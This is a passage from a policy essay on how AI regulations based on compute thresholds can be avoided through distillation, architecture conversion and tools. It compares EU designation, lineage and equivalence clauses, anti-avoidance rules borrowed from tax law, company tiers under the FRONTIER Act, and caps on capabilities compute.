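The main objection is that the Commission has to notice such a model first. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, but one whose model is below it can easily conclude that it has nothing to report. Read literally, Article 52 requires notification of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, but there is no number that marks when a model has them. A defender of the Act could reply that providers must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the Commission on request.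 But open models without systemic risk are exempt from that duty, and many distilled and converted models are open.

Designation matters more now than when legislators wrote the Act. At that time, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more compute reliably brought more capability, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The presumption was therefore usually right. As it becomes less accurate, the Commission will have to correct it more often, using a procedure designed for exceptions.

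### Following a model's descendants

A lineage clause covers a model because of the model it came from. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* had one for "covered model derivatives", which included copies of a covered model that were unmodified, fine-tuned or otherwise modified, or combined with other software. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives would cause critical harm. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model heavily enough would have become the developer of a new one. The threshold was initially 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million, and from 2027 a state agency would have set the amount of compute.

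Every kind of derivative in the bill was a copy. A model with converted attention layers would probably have qualified as a derivative, because engineers make it by modifying a copy of the original. A distilled model would not have qualified, because it has its own parameters and is only trained on the original's outputs.

New York's RAISE Act tried to close that gap. As signed in December 2025, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The Act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

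Developers could avoid this definition in several ways. The converted models discussed earlier are the same size as their originals, so converting them did not involve training a smaller model with a larger one. A developer who trains the student on its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token, could argue that this is reinforcement learning. The clause also applied only to students of models above the compute threshold, so it did not cover a student of a student.

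The definition of a large developer limited the clause further. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original Act applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total. Training the student with 100 billion parameters took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6 million at the prices Pistillo and Villalobos used. That is just over the $5 million threshold, but a company that had made only this student from a rival's model would have spent far less than $100 million in total. The clause therefore mainly applied to companies that had also trained the teacher.

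On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amended version that no longer mentions distillation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When she signed the original, she had raised concerns and made her signature conditional on changes. Cooley says most of the changes align the law with California's and gives no separate reason for removing distillation. The state also dropped a ban on deploying frontier models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so even a student model that the law covered would now face lighter duties.

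California's legislators had also compromised on SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue condition for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. New York adopted these changes when it copied California's definitions.

A lineage clause also depends on proving that one model descends from another. Copies are fairly easy to recognise, because fine-tuning leaves most parameters close to their original values. A developer could disguise a copy by rescaling its neurons, but an inspector could still match the two models by putting both into a standard form. A student model trained on a teacher's answers doesn't have parameters that resemble the teacher's in this way. The teacher's developer may have logs of the questions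 and answers, as Anthropic had for its 16 million exchanges, but these prove only that someone collected the text, not which model was trained on it. Some developers could watermark their models' text with a statistical pattern that leaves a trace in any model trained on it, though a rival can weaken the trace by paraphrasing the text first. The best evidence is the student developer's training records, which a regulator can obtain only from a company within its jurisdiction.

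Chains of distillation are harder still to regulate. If model A trains B and B trains C, a clause like New York's stops at B. Extending it to every later generation would eventually cover almost every new model, since developers train on web pages that older models helped to write. A law could require a minimum share of training text from a covered model, but a chain dilutes that share. If half of B's text came from A and half of C's came from B, only a quarter of C's can be traced to A, even if C has inherited most of A's skill at programming. New York's reference to "similar or equivalent capabilities" was a better limit because it would have exempted descendants that had become harmless, but it required someone to test whether two models were equivalent.

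The strongest complaint against SB 1047's clause was that it held developers responsible for what others did with their models, which is especially hard on developers who publish their models' parameters. The California Legislature partly addressed this complaint in one draft, which required developers to report safety incidents only for derivatives in their own custody, control or possession.

### Equivalence clauses

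Legislators can also cover models that perform as well as those above the threshold, regardless of their origin. In 2024, for example, an early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

Because the clause specified a date, its compute threshold would fall automatically as algorithms improved. If algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, it had the same effect as a roughly ninefold increase between mid-2024 and December 2026. The clause would now cover models trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the threshold that California's AB 1 would set by a new vote. By the end of 2030, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a training run of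 that size would cost about $250,000 at the prices Pistillo and Villalobos used. A law written for the largest companies could then apply to university departments.

Whether that would be a mistake depends on the danger. Many models that match a 2024 model's average performance won't be able to help a novice make a pathogen, and a clause based on common benchmarks can't distinguish them from the models that can.

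Developers also objected that they couldn't know in advance whether a model would qualify. Later versions of the bill dropped the clause, which had made the threshold adapt automatically, and required training to cost more than $100 million. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee presented the cost condition as one developers could rely on, stressing that only a future law could change it.

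Patent law has long experience with similar clauses. A competitor can often copy the idea of a patented invention while changing one detail, so that the patent's wording no longer covers the copy. Under the doctrine of equivalents, an American court can still find infringement. In *Graver Tank v. Linde Air Products* (1950), the patent covered a welding material made with certain metal silicates, such as magnesium silicate. The competitor used manganese silicate, which the wording did not include. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of infringement because the substitute did substantially the same thing in substantially the same way and gave the same result.

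The middle condition makes this test partly structural. The model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP would probably meet it, since it works the same way a covered model does. Whether a model with converted attention layers meets it is arguable, because such a model uses earlier text in a different way. Block's table of conversations would surely fail. A regulator concerned with misuse would want to drop this condition and compare only what the models do, but patent law's experience would then be a weaker guide.

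Courts have also applied the doctrine to numerical limits. In *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), a patent covered a way of purifying dye at a pH of about 6 to 9, and a competitor worked at 5. The Supreme Court held that judges must look for an equivalent of each element in the patent, not of the invention as a whole, or the elements would lose their meaning. It also held that if inventors narrow a patent application by adding a limit and can't explain why, courts should presume that they gave up whatever lies beyond it. By the same logic, New York would struggle to argue that its amended law still covers distilled models, because legislators deliberately removed them.

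Patent disputes come to court after the product exists, and the patent owner has a financial reason to sue and pay for experts. An AI regulator would have to act sooner, on behalf of a public that doesn't know which models to complain about. Vagueness is also a greater problem when the law imposes penalties, as in American drug analogue cases, where prosecutors must prove that a substance is "substantially similar" to a controlled drug. A legislature could reduce this problem by starting the duties only after an official finding of equivalence, as happens when the European Commission designates a model. Developers would then have notice, but a dangerous model could be in use before the finding.

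### Judging the purpose of a design

Tax authorities have fought a version of this problem for a century, because many taxes depend on the form of a transaction, which lawyers can change. In the leading American case, which began in 1928, Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a third company, had the shares transferred to it as part of a "reorganization", closed it six days after creating it and received the shares herself. She then sold them for $133,333 and claimed the lower tax on a capital gain.

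Every step matched the statute's definition of a reorganisation. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but held that what Gregory had done was not "the thing which the statute intended", because the new company had no business and existed only to pass on the shares. Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010. A transaction now has to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose besides reducing federal income tax.

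Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, has a stricter test. A main purpose of the arrangement must have been to obtain a tax advantage, and the arrangement must be abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the tax provisions concerned. The tax authority has to prove this, and must first consult an independent panel. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme in which a company rewarded staff with gold bullion.

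An AI law could borrow this approach by letting regulators disregard any step a developer took mainly to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer plans to train one model with 1.06 × 10^26 operations but instead trains two with 5.3 × 10^25 each, one for programming and one for everything else. It sells them as a single product that routes each question to the right model. If its engineers objected that this made the product worse and its lawyers insisted, the arrangement would look much like Gregory's third company, and the regulator could add the two totals. But dividing work between specialised models can also save money, and the developer would say that it used two models for that reason.

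Regulators would need internal documents to decide such cases. A duty to explain design choices, like the duty to describe emission software, would give them a starting point. Nvidia's public statements about the A800 would have made proof easy, but the company could still have argued that building a chip below a published threshold is a reasonable response to it. A legislature that sets an exact threshold invites people to stay under it, and nobody would call it abusive to train a smaller model and stop there.

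An anti-avoidance rule would reduce certainty for honest developers too. Heim and Koessler value the early certainty that compute thresholds provide, but under such a rule a regulator might reject a developer's calculation after months of training. Britain offers taxpayers no formal advance clearance under its anti-avoidance rule and relies on the rule's high bar to protect ordinary tax planning. An AI regulator could offer advance rulings, but would have to issue them quickly enough not to delay training.

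The larger weakness of a rule about purpose is that most of the models a compute threshold misses were not designed to avoid it. Such a rule would not cover Anthropic's efficiently trained Claude models or Meta's distilled Llama models. It works best as a backstop against artificial arrangements, where it could spare legislators from predicting each one.

### Rules for companies

Some proposals regulate the developer instead of the model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed selecting companies by a measure such as their spending on AI research and development, then regulating how those companies manage risk overall. A company can create danger through poor security or by using a model internally, and neither depends on how much compute went into a particular training run. Financial regulators similarly supervise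 a bank as well as the products it sells.

A rule of this kind is hard to escape by redesigning a model. A company that spends billions of dollars remains covered even if it trains more efficiently, distils its models or replaces their attention layers. But the rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Someone who spent $16 million distilling a rival's model would fall far below a $1 billion spending condition. Defenders of the rule can answer that dangerous abilities usually appear first at the largest companies, which gives governments time to prepare before those abilities spread. The amount of time depends on how fast distillation and better algorithms make the abilities cheap.

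The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July, combines this approach with a compute threshold. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties depend on its size over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
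|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

To guard against creative accounting, the bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation however a company records it in its financial or tax accounts, and it counts a company together with its affiliates. But the July definition of an affiliate oddly mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a company might argue that a subsidiary it owns directly is not an affiliate.

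A company must also meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would stay out of the upper tiers, even if it were training a very capable model with no customers to notice problems. Since the compute threshold comes first, a company whose models all fall below 10^26 would have no duties under the bill, however much it spent. Even a covered company's framework applies only to its frontier models, so it would not cover student models the company distils below the threshold.

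Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, but allows them only to "increase" it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) confirms this limit. The limit protects smaller developers from a regulator expanding its reach, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover models like the Claude models McCandlish described.

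These tiers may not survive. The bill began with sponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. They describe it as the least prescriptive of three serious bills before Congress, with no binding federal safety standards.

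Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require testing before companies use models, even internally. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

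### Limits on what compute is for

The SAFE AI Act would also let the federal testing centre require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. Several proposals from November 2026 would limit compute by its purpose, as California's SB 27 would. Their supporters want to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up, which they call pacing. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to put it into practice.

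In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that a company log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long and with which data. The company would classify each job, publish the totals every two weeks or so, and let an outside auditor check them. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research, which makes AI more capable, and 19 percent to serving customers. In a version on their organisation's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

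A company subject to such a cap would want to call its research something else, so Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities. Safety research that also makes models more capable counts in full. So does running a coding agent to prepare a training run, although the company might describe that as ordinary internal use. Conversations with customers count if the company later trains on them.

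Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from the same concern. They want a definition that experts could apply consistently and that would let the limit slow progress even if companies reframed their work. They observe that counting everything an AI company does would achieve this but leave no compute for safety research or customers. They therefore exclude some categories and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They care little about activities that use little compute, which spares an auditor many small disputes.

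These definitions are functional, so they depend on judgements about effects. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and many borderline cases. They also accept that a company may misclassify work, or move it to compute outside the audit, without intending to deceive. They propose that the company publish descriptions of about 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random and weighted by compute. They think further auditing could keep the error near 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

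Counting mixed research against the cap closes a loophole, but may discourage useful work. A company limited to 15 percent would probably give up a safety experiment that slightly improves its models before it gave up the training run for its next product. A percentage cap also lets capabilities research grow with the company's total compute. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent initially reduces this research by about three quarters, but if total compute then grew to about 4.3 times its original size, the company could do as much capabilities research as before.

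Other limits would need the same records. One alternative would require companies to use older models for AI research, such as ones at least several months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours compute caps but finds the two close, and would ideally combine them. A company could evade either by doing forbidden work on unmonitored chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) concludes that nearly every limit on what goes into AI research requires verified accounts of how compute is allocated.

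Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss, would avoid the need to classify work. But developers can manipulate perplexity too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, because the letter occurs there, and so would appear weaker than it was.

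### Testing the designs against three redesigns

Suppose one company distils a frontier model into a student model below every compute threshold, another replaces a frontier model's attention layers, and a customer connects a model to a search engine and a code interpreter. The table assumes that each system still has the capabilities that concerned the legislature. Its company rules come from the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and its lineage rules come from the clauses that California and New York abandoned.

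| Design | Distillation | Architecture conversion | External tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption with designation (EU) | Missed by the presumption unless the teacher's compute counts; the Commission can designate the student | Original compute still counts, but a converter who adds less than a third has no duties as a new provider | The Commission can consider tools when it designates a model |
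| Lineage clause | New York's covered some students of large developers; SB 1047's covered none | SB 1047's probably covered it; New York's did not if the size stayed the same | SB 1047's covered it if the original model was covered |
| Equivalence clause | Covered if the student matches on the chosen tests | Depends on the tests: a conversion can nearly keep its exam score and lose long-text retrieval | Missed unless the tests allow the same tools |
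| Anti-avoidance rule | Covered only if avoidance was a main purpose | Usually missed, because the purpose is cheaper inference | Usually missed, because the purpose is a more useful product |
| Company tiers (FRONTIER Act) | Student missed, even if its developer is covered | Covered if the converter is a large frontier developer and the original compute counts | A developer that adds tools may have to reassess the model; a customer has no such duty |
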